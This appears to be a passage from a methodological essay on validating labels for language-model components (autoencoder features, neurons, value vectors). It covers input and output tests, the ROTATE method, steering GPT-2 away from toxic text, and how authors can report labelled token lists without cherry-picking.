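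The output test checks whether a judge can match the label to text that the model writes when the researchers amplify the component. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think" and "We", for up to 25 tokens, while the researchers hold the component's activation at a fixed value. They use two positive and two negative values, which gives 12 texts. They make two more sets the same way with two other randomly chosen components. GPT-4o mini reads the label and all three sets and picks the set that fits the label best. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

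The fixed values have to be large enough to affect the text without ruining it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose them using KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from those of the unaltered model. They aimed for divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. When they doubled these targets, the text for a component labelled "purchasing activities" degenerated into long repetitions of "purchase". A judge could easily match that text to the label, but the model would hardly ever write it on its own.

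### How labels from token lists scored

The usual way to label a component is to show a language model the passages that activate it most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared such labels with labels based on the component's top 50 and bottom 50 tokens:

| Autoencoder features | Input test: activating text | Input test: token list | Output test: activating text | Output test: token list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
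| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7% | 6.3% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4% | 23.7% | 44.1% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4% | 20.2% | 49.6% | 48.2% |

Labels from token lists did much worse on the input test than labels from activating text. The gap was smaller for the ordinary Llama neurons, where 71.2% of token-list labels passed, compared with 85.6% of labels from activating text, but an arbitrary label should pass about half the time there.

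The paper's main claim is that output-based methods, including token lists, describe a component's effect on the model's text better than activating passages do. This held for features from Gemma-2's residual stream, where the judge matched 56.5% of the token-list labels and 49.2% of the labels from activating passages. But in the table, token lists lead only for GPT-2's feed-forward features, by 4.3 points, and each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points. The differences in the other two rows are well within the margins of error. The advantage of token lists on the output test thus depends on the model and the kind of component.

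These scores also include lucky guesses. If the judge recognises the right set for a share k of the labels and guesses for the rest, then

observed = k + (1 − k) / 3

An observed score of 56.5% then means the judge recognised about 35% of the sets, and 38.3% means about 7%. A failure does not always mean the label is wrong, because some components may change the text too little for anyone to notice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward features are harder to steer because each layer changes the model's state only gradually.

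A label can also be right about the output and wrong about the input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only the token list would expect the feature to fire on battle scenes, while the activating text alone would not lead a reader to expect "war" among the promoted words. Labels based on both sources usually did better than labels based on either alone. For GPT-2's residual-stream features, combining the sources raised the scores to 59.6% on the input test and 47.2% on the output test.

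Human ratings gave similar results. Six graduate students rated labels for 100 random features of Gemma-2 2B on how well each label described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the text. Labels from activating text described inputs better, labels from token lists described outputs better, and combined labels did best on both. The advantage of token lists on outputs was slightly smaller than Gur-Arieh and colleagues had expected, and they suggest this is because people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many texts. They also warn that the input ratings may favour labels from activating text, because the students judged those labels against the same data used to write them.

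In a separate check of the judge, three graduate students did the output test for 100 features. GPT-4o mini did better than the students and passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. These results support using it as the judge, but the students' difficulty suggests that many of the effects were faint.

### What a passing label can still get wrong

The guess about scheduling passed both tests. It comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison of 100 pairs of labels, which included only labels that had passed. The label from the token list and the label from activating text were similar in 41% of the pairs and had no clear relation in 13%.

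The tests could not have shown that "scheduling" was a guess, because they reward literal matches. The researchers told Gemini to include words from the label in its sentences, and they told the judge to look for those words or their themes. If the feature responds to time words, a sentence containing "weekend" may activate it even if nobody is planning anything. To test the guess, the researchers would need sentences with time words but no plans ("It rained for three weeks") and sentences with plans but no time words ("Anna booked the hall for the wedding"). If only the first kind activated the feature, the author should drop "scheduling" from the label and keep the time words.

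A harder test is to predict what will activate a component that nobody has seen active. Some autoencoder features are "dead", meaning no text in a reference dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B and tried to activate each one with 150 sentences based on its labels and 1,450 random combinations of tokens from its lists. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones.

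The tokens, rather than the labels, accounted for most of the revived features. A single token from the lists, placed after the beginning-of-text marker, activated 73% of these features, whereas sentences written from the labels activated only 12%. Because each feature was tested with so many inputs, some successes could also be due to chance. Trying the same number of tokens from other features' lists would show how many.

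### Splitting a neuron before labelling it

If a neuron does several unrelated things, no short label will describe it well. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore split a neuron's weight vector into several directions and label each one. Their method, called ROTATE, turns the weight vector w into a new vector v of the same length and adjusts v to minimise

L = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(Ev)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

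The first term favours a vocabulary projection in which a few tokens score far from the rest (kurtosis is measured so that a normal distribution scores 0). The second term keeps v from pointing too far from w, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Once v stops changing, the program masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. In one Gemma neuron, it found separate directions for "ride", "platform" and "school" within a single input vector.

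Finding the directions requires no text, but a language model labels each direction using both its top 50 tokens and passages that activate it. The results therefore do not measure how well token lists work alone.

Avrahamy and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the input test. A language model wrote 40 matching and 40 unrelated sentences for each label, and the label passed only if the matching ones activated the neuron significantly more at the 5% level. They called the share that passed faithfulness:

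| Directions | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Closest autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Chance baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE clearly beats chance, though more than half of its Gemma labels fail. The chance baseline is well above the 5% the significance level might suggest, probably because 40 sentences about one topic will often activate a neuron a little more than 40 unrelated sentences, even if the topic has nothing to do with the neuron's main function. A significant result alone is therefore weak evidence for a label.

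Avrahamy and colleagues also tested a simpler way to split a neuron, using its ordinary vocabulary projection. They took the top 50 tokens as one direction, masked them, took the next 50, and so on, then labelled each group as before. On 20 Gemma neurons, faithfulness was 0.10, below chance. In another test, a judge saw a passage that activated the neuron and tried to pick the right label from five. It succeeded 4% of the time for this baseline and 55–60% for ROTATE, compared with 20% for guessing.

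This casts doubt on labels taken from far down the ranking, but less clearly on labels taken from the usual top-token list. The first 50 tokens supply only one of the baseline's groups, and later groups may have no theme. The test also covered few neurons and used their input vectors, not the value vectors they write with.

The directions ROTATE finds are hard to see in the ordinary projection. For 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where each direction's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's own projection, and 97.1% fell outside the top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected of randomly chosen tokens. The faithfulness scores suggest that many of the directions reflect structure that a top-token list hides. If ROTATE were only drifting towards any direction with a striking list, its directions should not have beaten chance by so much.

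To test whether the directions cause the neuron to fire, Avrahamy and colleagues removed them one at a time. They assigned each passage that strongly activated a neuron to the direction v that best matched the model's state x. Removing v from the neuron's input vector reduced the activation to nearly zero on v's own passages and left it almost unchanged on the others. Part of this follows from the way they assigned the passages. If v has length 1, removing it changes the neuron's response to

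w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

and they had chosen the passages for which v · x was larger than for any other direction. The calculation does not guarantee that the activation will fall almost to zero, so the result still says something about how well the directions separate. But it would have been the same whatever label anyone had given v.

For value vectors, they inserted the vector into a prompt that encouraged the model to describe the vector's contents, and counted how many of the generated tokens were among a direction's top 50. Removing that direction reduced the share of these tokens by 87–90%. Removing a different direction from the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average, with wide variation. This is good evidence that a direction's token list describes something the value vector contains, though the test again did not use the labels.

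### When every top token is wrong

Even an accurate label for one component may not explain what the model predicts, because many components add to the same scores. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic give an example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When finishing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN".

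Three paths contribute to the score of every token: a direct path from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the feed-forward layer. If a researcher projects each path's contribution onto the vocabulary, the top tokens are "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". None of them is right, but all three paths give "E" a fairly high score. The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

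| Token | Direct | Attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Mrs | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| ely | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| ATION | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

If these were the only four tokens, "E" would have a probability of 89%. Labelling each of the three paths by its top token would not explain this prediction.

Some high scores reflect connections that don't help the model's predictions. Projecting the input vector for "IN" onto the vocabulary ranks "utions" first, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues found that this connection only makes the model's predictions worse. They attribute such connections to compression, since the model has to fit many more connections into its 256-dimensional state than it can keep separate. Other paths lower the score for "utions" so much that the mistake has little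 effect on the predictions.

They therefore measure how much a connection changes the model's predictions, a quantity they call effectiveness. For a connection that leads directly to a token's score, it is

effectiveness = ½ r² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where r is the token's score in the projection, s is how active the source is, and p is the probability that the model gives the token. A high score matters little if the token is never plausible when the source is active. With equal activity, a token with a score of 1 and a probability of 20% counts almost 180 times as much as one with a score of 3 and a probability of 0.01%. When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second, behind "T".

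The ordinary ranking is sometimes fine. One of the model's features responds to Chinese text, and its top tokens are mostly parts of Chinese characters, which help the model predict. But another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its top tokens are in Arabic script, so a labeller who saw only that list would probably name the wrong language.

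Oskin requires a component's name to be both coherent, meaning that the tokens share something, and verified against what the model does. What a component writes depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires. Oskin therefore finds that a value vector alone narrows the answer only to a seventh of the vocabulary. For GPT-2, that would leave about 7,180 tokens, so a list of 30 makes the answer look far more precise than it is.

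Oskin instead names what a component writes based on the predictions it contributes to when the model runs. This method named close to half of the components in each model, and the share of a component's contribution that its name covered helped predict the damage from deleting it. The sign of the activation also matters, because in models with gated neurons, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations. Reading their token lists without the sign would give the wrong tokens.

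A badly designed test can also reject a correct description. Oskin compared what components in the middle of a model write with what later components read. Scoring the writing component through the output vocabulary and the reading component in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02, as if the two were unconnected. Scoring both in the reading component's coordinates raised the correlation to 0.28.

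### Ten vectors that made GPT-2 less toxic

In 2022, Geva and colleagues ran a more practical test of token lists, using the ten value vectors they had picked by hand, in under five minutes, for words such as "safe". They fixed the vectors' coefficients at 3 while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce very toxic text. The Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, then scored the continuations for toxicity.

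They also tried a second set of ten vectors, drawn at random from those whose top 30 tokens received very low toxicity scores from the same service.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | – | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | −47% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors from the automatic score | 52.7% | −10% | 23.8 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The hand-picked vectors raised it by about 17%, so toxicity may have fallen partly because GPT-2's text got worse overall. This probably doesn't explain most of the reduction, since the automatically chosen vectors raised perplexity by 10% but reduced toxicity much less. A different method, in which the model lowers the probability of words it associates with toxic text, reduced toxicity by 37% with a perplexity of 23.9.

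The experiment has an important advantage over most labelled lists because the researchers used top-token lists to choose the vectors before seeing their effect, and the effect went in the predicted direction. If these lists had nothing to do with what value vectors do, choosing vectors this way should not have worked so well.

It tells us much less about individual labels, because some of the ten lists are quite mixed:

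| Layer | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 17 | peaceful, stable, healthy, calm, trustworthy, impartial, stability, credibility, respected, peace |
| 17 | should, should, MUST, ought, wisely, Should, SHOULD, safely, shouldn, urgently |
| 15 | safe, neither, safer, course, safety, safe, Safe, apologize, Compact, cart |
| 23 | free, fit, legal, und, Free, leg, pless, sound, qualified, Free |

The list from "peaceful" to "peace" fits the purpose well. The next list is mostly about obligation, and "safely" and "wisely" may have drawn attention to it. "Safety" describes about half of the list that ends in "cart". The last list could be about approval or legal status, and three of its tokens are fragments. The vector with "Messages" and "Relations" was also one of the ten, and it would have counted as a success with any of the labels "diplomacy", "commitment" or "acceptance".

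Geva and colleagues turned on all ten vectors together, so a few of them could have produced most of the effect. They also kept the vectors at a high strength throughout the text. The result shows what the vectors can do when they are turned up, but not when they activate in GPT-2's normal operation or what they do then.

The comparison with the automatic set also has a flaw. All ten hand-picked vectors come from layers 14 to 23 of a 24-layer model, where they have a fairly direct effect on the output. If the random draw included vectors from early layers, some of the gap between 47% and 10% could be due to the vectors' depth rather than their meaning. No comparison used vectors with a clear but irrelevant theme. Promoting words about cooking, for example, might also reduce toxicity by changing the subject.

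A better control would use vectors from the same layers, with similar lengths and equally coherent word lists about neutral topics. To test each label, a researcher could write down which words the vector should make more common and how much it should reduce toxicity, then turn on that vector alone. Setting its coefficient to −3 should make those words rarer. If a vector labelled "safety" reduced toxicity without making the text more about safety, it would still be useful, but its label would be wrong.

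## Reporting labelled lists so that a reader can judge them

Random samples, baselines, second labellers and behavioural tests help a reader only if the author reports them. A printed token list does not show how many other lists the author read or what instructions the labeller had. Each item below lets a reader check for an error that the lists alone would hide:

| What to report | Error it exposes |
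|---|---|
| Population: the model, layers, type of vector and projection conventions | Presenting a result from favourable layers as a result about the whole model |
| Sampling rule, with the random seed | Picking vectors by hand |
| Number of lists inspected | Finding a few good lists in a very long search |
| Criteria for choosing which lists to print | Showing the best lists as if they were typical |
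| Complete lists, including stray tokens | Choosing a label that fits only the printed tokens |
| Labelling instructions, including whether "no theme" was a possible answer | Themes that the instructions encouraged |
| Number of labellers, and whether they knew which lists were random | Relying on one person's opinion, or searching random lists less hard |
| Baseline | Themes that random vectors produce just as often |
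| Failures: unreadable lists, failed tests and abandoned methods | Calculating a success rate from the successes |

Readers mainly need the number of lists inspected and the baseline to judge an existence claim, and the sampling rule and the failures to judge a prevalence claim.

Geva and colleagues reported most of these items for their 2022 study, but not how many people labelled each list, whether those people were blinded, or the results for individual lists. A few sentences and a data file would have filled these gaps.

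### How much a sample can show

Suppose an author draws ten value vectors at random and finds that five have readable lists. The best estimate of the true share is 50%, but a sample of ten leaves a lot of room for luck. If p is the observed share and n the number of vectors, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Readable vectors | 95% interval |
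|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| 50 of 100 | 40–60% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47–53% |

Model size hardly affects the precision of a random sample. A sample of 100 value vectors is about as precise for a model with ten million of them as for the smallest GPT-2.

Samples of ten are especially risky when an author compares layers. Suppose exactly half of the vectors in each of 12 layers are readable, and the author draws ten from each. By chance alone, the worst layer will typically have two or three readable vectors and the best will have seven or eight. A chart of these results would seem to show large differences between layers that are equally readable.

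Even if none of the n sampled vectors is readable, the true share of readable vectors could be above zero. If that share is p, the chance of drawing n unreadable vectors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (slightly less for small samples), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An author who reads 120 random lists from the smallest GPT-2 without finding a theme can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a share above about 2.5%, but up to about 900 of the model's vectors could still be readable.

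These intervals count each vector as one observation. Many results are shares of tokens, though, and the tokens in a list are not independent. A vector that promotes one food word will probably promote others, and a labeller who has found a theme will look for more words that fit it. If ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same list and each list has m tokens, the sample is worth only

effective number of tokens = total tokens / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

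In the 2022 study, labellers assigned 37% of the tokens in 120 GPT-2 lists to a concept, compared with 16% in ten random lists. The margin of error depends heavily on ρ, which the published figures do not reveal:

| Correlation within a list | Margin on 37% | Margin on 16% | Margin on the 21-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.6 points | ±4 points | ±4 points |
| 0.5 | ±6 points | ±16 points | ±17 points |
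| 1 | ±9 points | ±23 points | ±24 points |

These margins are rough, especially for the baseline, which has only ten lists and accounts for most of the uncertainty. The gap could be anything from very solid to indistinguishable from zero. If a paper reports the number of labelled tokens in each list, readers can calculate the margin themselves by repeatedly resampling whole lists.

### Choosing lists after a fair sample

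An author with 100 randomly chosen lists will usually print only a few, and could again pick the best ones. Oskin had a similar problem in choosing which predictions to show in full, and for each of 18 models drew up to 20 at random from held-out text, using filters fixed in advance. The filters required that the model give its top choice a probability of at least 30%, that the predicted token contain a letter, and that the context not be one token repeated. They left only 11 predictions for the main model.

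For each prediction, Oskin found a set of components that could produce it on their own. Oskin then kept the two predictions whose sets were closest to the median size. Choosing the smallest sets would have made the paper's claim that few components are needed look stronger. Oskin did not consider how readable the components were when choosing. Later pages show predictions chosen for an unusual feature, and Oskin labels them as such.

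In the text, Oskin reports keeping two predictions per model, but in a caption, Oskin describes one of them as "one of the four" nearest the median. The inconsistency probably makes little difference, but a reader could notice it only because Oskin wrote the rule down.

Oskin also prints six unselected lists of the 40 tokens that most strongly activate a neuron. One starts with "from, by, your, these, each, them, as, with", which could look like a list of grammatical words, but later entries include "says", "used", "6", "K" and "9". For a typical neuron in this model, the top eight of 512 candidate tokens account for only 18% of the total response, and the top 32 for 42%. These lists show inputs rather than vocabulary projections, but a short list of top tokens can mislead in the same way. Oskin prints any labels beside the tokens, so a reader can disagree with them.

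Authors can also show how unusual each printed example is. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend showing where an example lies in the distribution of whatever the author is measuring. For a value vector, that could be the percentile of its kurtosis among all the vectors in its layer. A note such as "sharper than 97% of this layer" would stop a reader from mistaking an extreme vector for a typical one.

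### Choices that would have improved the numbers

Reporting failures includes reporting the analyses that would have given a better result. Oskin devotes a long appendix to these, much of it on how well a neuron's weights identify the eight tokens that activate it most. In the main model, the score for this was 34.6% when Oskin ranked the tokens within each text and averaged the ranks, and 52.4% when Oskin averaged the activations instead. Both methods are defensible, since averaging ranks finds the tokens that activate a neuron most reliably and averaging activations finds those that activate it most strongly.

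Leaving out neurons that no token clearly activates would have added about six points to the score. Oskin had considered this as a way to make comparisons between models fairer, but it favours whichever model has more such neurons. Using 32 texts instead of four to build the table of token representations raised the score from 34.6% to 40.2%. Oskin considers this a real improvement in the estimate, but readers can compare scores from two studies only if both report the number of texts.

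The choice of average also affects comparisons between designs. Switching from average activations to ranks lowers the main model's score by 17.8 points but lowers the score of one of Oskin's alternative designs by only 1.7. The alternative's lead over the main model therefore grows from about a third higher to about double. Oskin reports both versions and declines to base any claim on the ratio. A reader who saw only one version would have no reason to suspect that the size of the lead depended on the averaging method.

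Oskin also lists all eight training runs, and decided which had failed before calculating any readability scores, based on how well each run predicted text. The failed runs had higher readability scores, so someone who chose runs after seeing the scores could have favoured them.

### What the labeller saw

Printing the exact labelling instructions lets readers find problems the author may have missed. *Beyond Linear Concepts*, in which a language model names clusters of activations, prints its prompts in full. The evidence, raw answers and cleaned labels were also kept.

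The naming prompt includes the model's name and the layer's depth, and advises the labeller to "prefer a specific, distinctive label over a generic one". It does not offer "no theme" as an answer, so readers can expect some confident names for clusters whose members have little in common. For late layers, the prompt also tells the labeller to give heavy weight to the tokens the model predicts next. If these names had been used to show that late layers are more closely related to output, the prompt could have produced that result.

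They avoided this problem by classifying the clusters with a separate prompt that omits the names, the model and the layer, and allows the answer "unclear". The labeller's knowledge of depth therefore cannot explain the finding that later layers have more clusters linked to both input and output. Their tables also include failures, such as a pairing of "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols" among the closest matches between two versions of a model.

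Readers also can't tell from a single label how much it depended on chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports five labels for the same feature, each generated from a different sample of text. They included "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". Their simulation scores, which measure how well each label predicts the feature's activations, ranged from −0.47 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. An author who tried five samples and reported one could have reported a fairly good label or a terrible one. With token lists, the tokens stay the same, but changing the labelling model or the solved examples in its prompt can have a similar effect.

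Scores for labels need a baseline too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model sees a label and several passages with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the stored GPT-2 tests, the software had put an average of 3.6 marks on passages that should fail and 1.9 on those that should pass. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the label and only counted marks, given the number on failing passages. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage, was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

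A score of 83.8% means little if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. Chen recommends printing each score beside the best score that any such rule achieves on the same test. The labels may still be good, and Chen did not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

### Existing norms

The case for stricter reporting predates most research on token lists. Leavitt and Morcos warned that inspecting visualisations encourages cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can work like a Rorschach test in which researchers see what they already believe. They wrote mainly about image networks, but the warning applies equally to interpreting lists of words.

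They also show how to strengthen a hypothesis. They call "We should find feature-selective neurons" weak, even though it can be wrong, because it gives no baseline and no account of what the neurons do. Their strong version predicts how much damage disabling a neuron will cause and compares this with a rival explanation. "Some value vectors have readable lists" is weak in the same way. A stronger claim would be that turning up a vector labelled "food" raises the probability of food words outside the printed list, and raises it more than turning up a random mixture of vectors from the same layer does.

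*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up this argument and finds that intervention-based research comes closer to the standard but still falls short. A properly refutable claim would need a stable component, predictable effects and clear criteria for success and failure.

Several recent papers borrow remedies from other fields. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to reforms that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate, including preregistration (recording a plan before running the study) and corrections for making many comparisons. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) also calls for such corrections when researchers screen thousands of neurons. If an author tests all 36,864 value vectors in the smallest GPT-2 at the 5% level, about 1,840 will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so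 each vector would need a p-value below about 1.4 in a million.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers a different subject, but the template it proposes suits language-model labellers well. Researchers would fix the model version, settings and exact prompt, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from those they thought of later.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a ten-item checklist for methods that divide a prediction among the parts of an input. The checklist covers baselines, random seeds and known failures, but not how authors choose which examples to print.

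NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. According to the 2026 *paper information checklist*, claims should match how far the results can be expected to generalise. If taken seriously, this rule would exclude a claim about how common something is when the evidence is six hand-picked lists. But the rule does not mention examples, so a reviewer would have to recognise that it applies to them.

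Admitting a gap should do little harm to a paper's chances in review. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should benefit from being open about limitations. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) also list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, which could suit a careful study that finds few readable value vectors.

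### Why readers can't rely on catching it later

It is more important for authors to fix their rules in advance because cherry-picking is hard to detect from the finished paper. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that detection is very hard even when an auditor has the code and the random seeds.

A counterfactual explanation, unlike a vocabulary projection, describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that earning €10,000 more and working two more years would have secured the loan. If being male would also have secured it, the bank has a reason to leave that explanation out.

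In one test, the provider of the explanations claimed to choose those with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, though eight of the first 100 revealed the deception. At that rate, a random sample of ten would include no such case about 43% of the time.

Ordinary variation between runs also hid the selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the ban on sensitive features, while varying the random seeds. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average, so it looked better by the provider's stated standard. They conclude that reproducing a result shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not that the provider tried nothing else.

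Token lists are easier to audit in one respect, because a model has a fixed number of value vectors and anyone with the weights can project them all to see how unusual the published examples are. But readers can't tell from the weights how many seeds, prompts, list lengths or labellers the author tried.

An author who reports a random seed can still cherry-pick by trying several seeds and publishing the one with the best sample. Suppose half of a model's value vectors are readable, and the author draws a random sample of ten with each of 20 seeds. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one sample will contain eight or more readable vectors. If the author publishes only that seed, readers can reproduce the sample without learning that there were 19 others.

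Before seeing the lists, an author should fix the layers, the list length, the labelling instructions, the threshold for calling a list readable and the baseline, since any of these could otherwise be adjusted to suit the results. The author should also not be free to choose the random seed. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring a set of seeds in advance or combining the results from several. An author could also commit to using the next winning numbers of a public lottery as the seed.

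Even a dated plan does not prove that the author hadn't already looked at the data, because anyone can download GPT-2 and read its lists before writing the plan. Disclosing pilot work helps, as does testing on vectors that played no part in it. Chen, for example, looked at the data and then found another rule that scored well by counting marks, this time without being given the number in the failing passages. Chen marked its 90.5% score as unplanned, then froze the rule, registered a test and applied the rule to 500 new features, where it scored 90.2% against 84.4% for the language models.

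### One claim, written twice

The study below, including every number and token, is invented. The claim is that value vectors in the last four layers of the smallest GPT-2 stand for concepts. An author who relied on striking examples might write:

> Value vectors in GPT-2's late layers stand for concepts that people can recognise, as these examples show.

| Concept | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Weather | rain, storm, snow, thunder, frost |
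| Courts | judge, verdict, jury, appeal, trial |
| Sailing | sail, harbour, mast, deck, crew |
| Family | sister, uncle, mother, cousin, son |

A full report of the same study might read:

> In the last four layers of the smallest GPT-2, an estimated 29% of the 12,288 value vectors have a list in which two people independently see the same theme (58 of 200; 95% interval 23–36%), compared with 7% of random mixtures of value vectors from the same layers (14 of 200; 4–11%). The plan was registered after a pilot on 40 lists from an earlier layer, which are not in the results. A program drew 50 vectors from each of the four layers, using lottery numbers published after the plan as its seed, then applied the final layer normalisation and took the top 30 tokens without filtering them. Two labellers who were not authors read the 200 real and 200 random lists in mixed order, without knowing which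 were which. They could answer "no theme", and a theme had to cover at least ten different words. One labeller found a theme in 80 of the real lists and the other in 76, and they agreed on 86% of them (kappa 0.71). Neither found a theme in 108 lists. Both found one in 64, and a third person judged that their names for it meant the same thing in 58. Each of these 58 labels was tested with ten related words that were not in the list. The prediction was that turning up the vector would raise the probability of these words more than it did for 95% of random sets of ten words. This was true of 31 labels, and of four when the labels were shuffled among the vectors. The first readable list in the order of the draw, labelled "weather", was: rain, Rain, storm, snow, ader, rainfall, weather, storms, winds, 1987, flood, thunder, Senate, drought, humid, ikh, Weather, cloudy, parking, wet, frost, Bure,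 umbrella, whereas, forecast, tomato, hail, Klein, mist, ");". All 400 lists are in the data file.

The short version and the full report could describe the same 200 vectors. The weather vector appears in both, but the short version prints five of its tokens and leaves out ten that have nothing to do with weather. Readers of the full report can also test decisions they disagree with. Someone who thinks ten words are too few for a theme can recheck the 400 lists with a stricter minimum and see whether real vectors still do better than random mixtures.
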